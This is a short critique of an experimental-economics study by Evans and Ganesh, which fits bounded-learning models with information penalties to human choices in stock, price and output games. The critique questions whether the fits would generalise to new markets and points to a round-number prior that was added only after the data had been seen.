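In the stock game, two retailers share 90 units in proportion to their orders, and each could sell 50. In equilibrium both order the maximum of 100, but people mostly ordered 60 to 80. In the price game, the bounded learners reproduced price swings much larger than rational predictions would cause.

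The bounded learners clearly describe these people better than perfect rationality does. But people's choices varied, so almost any model with some randomness would beat one that predicts everyone does the same thing. The best fits always included some variation between agents, which suggests that a single level of randomness isn't enough. The test data also came from the same games as the fitted data, so they don't show whether the fitted penalties would predict behaviour in a new market.

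In the output games, people also favoured round numbers such as 15 and 25, a preference that rewards alone don't explain. A prior that favours round numbers fitted the resulting peaks in their choices, but Evans and Ganesh added it after seeing the data and left it out of the comparison.

Their penalty also differs from Mu and colleagues' because its prior is fixed. If that prior gives every action equal probability, the penalty is an entropy bonus. The difference matters in the stock and output games, where the rules and demand never changed and players could observe only earlier rounds. An agent with a true information penalty could choose the same profitable quantity in every round without being penalised, however heavily the penalty was weighted. The spread in people's choices must therefore have some other cause, such as random error or differences in what they expected their rivals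 to do.
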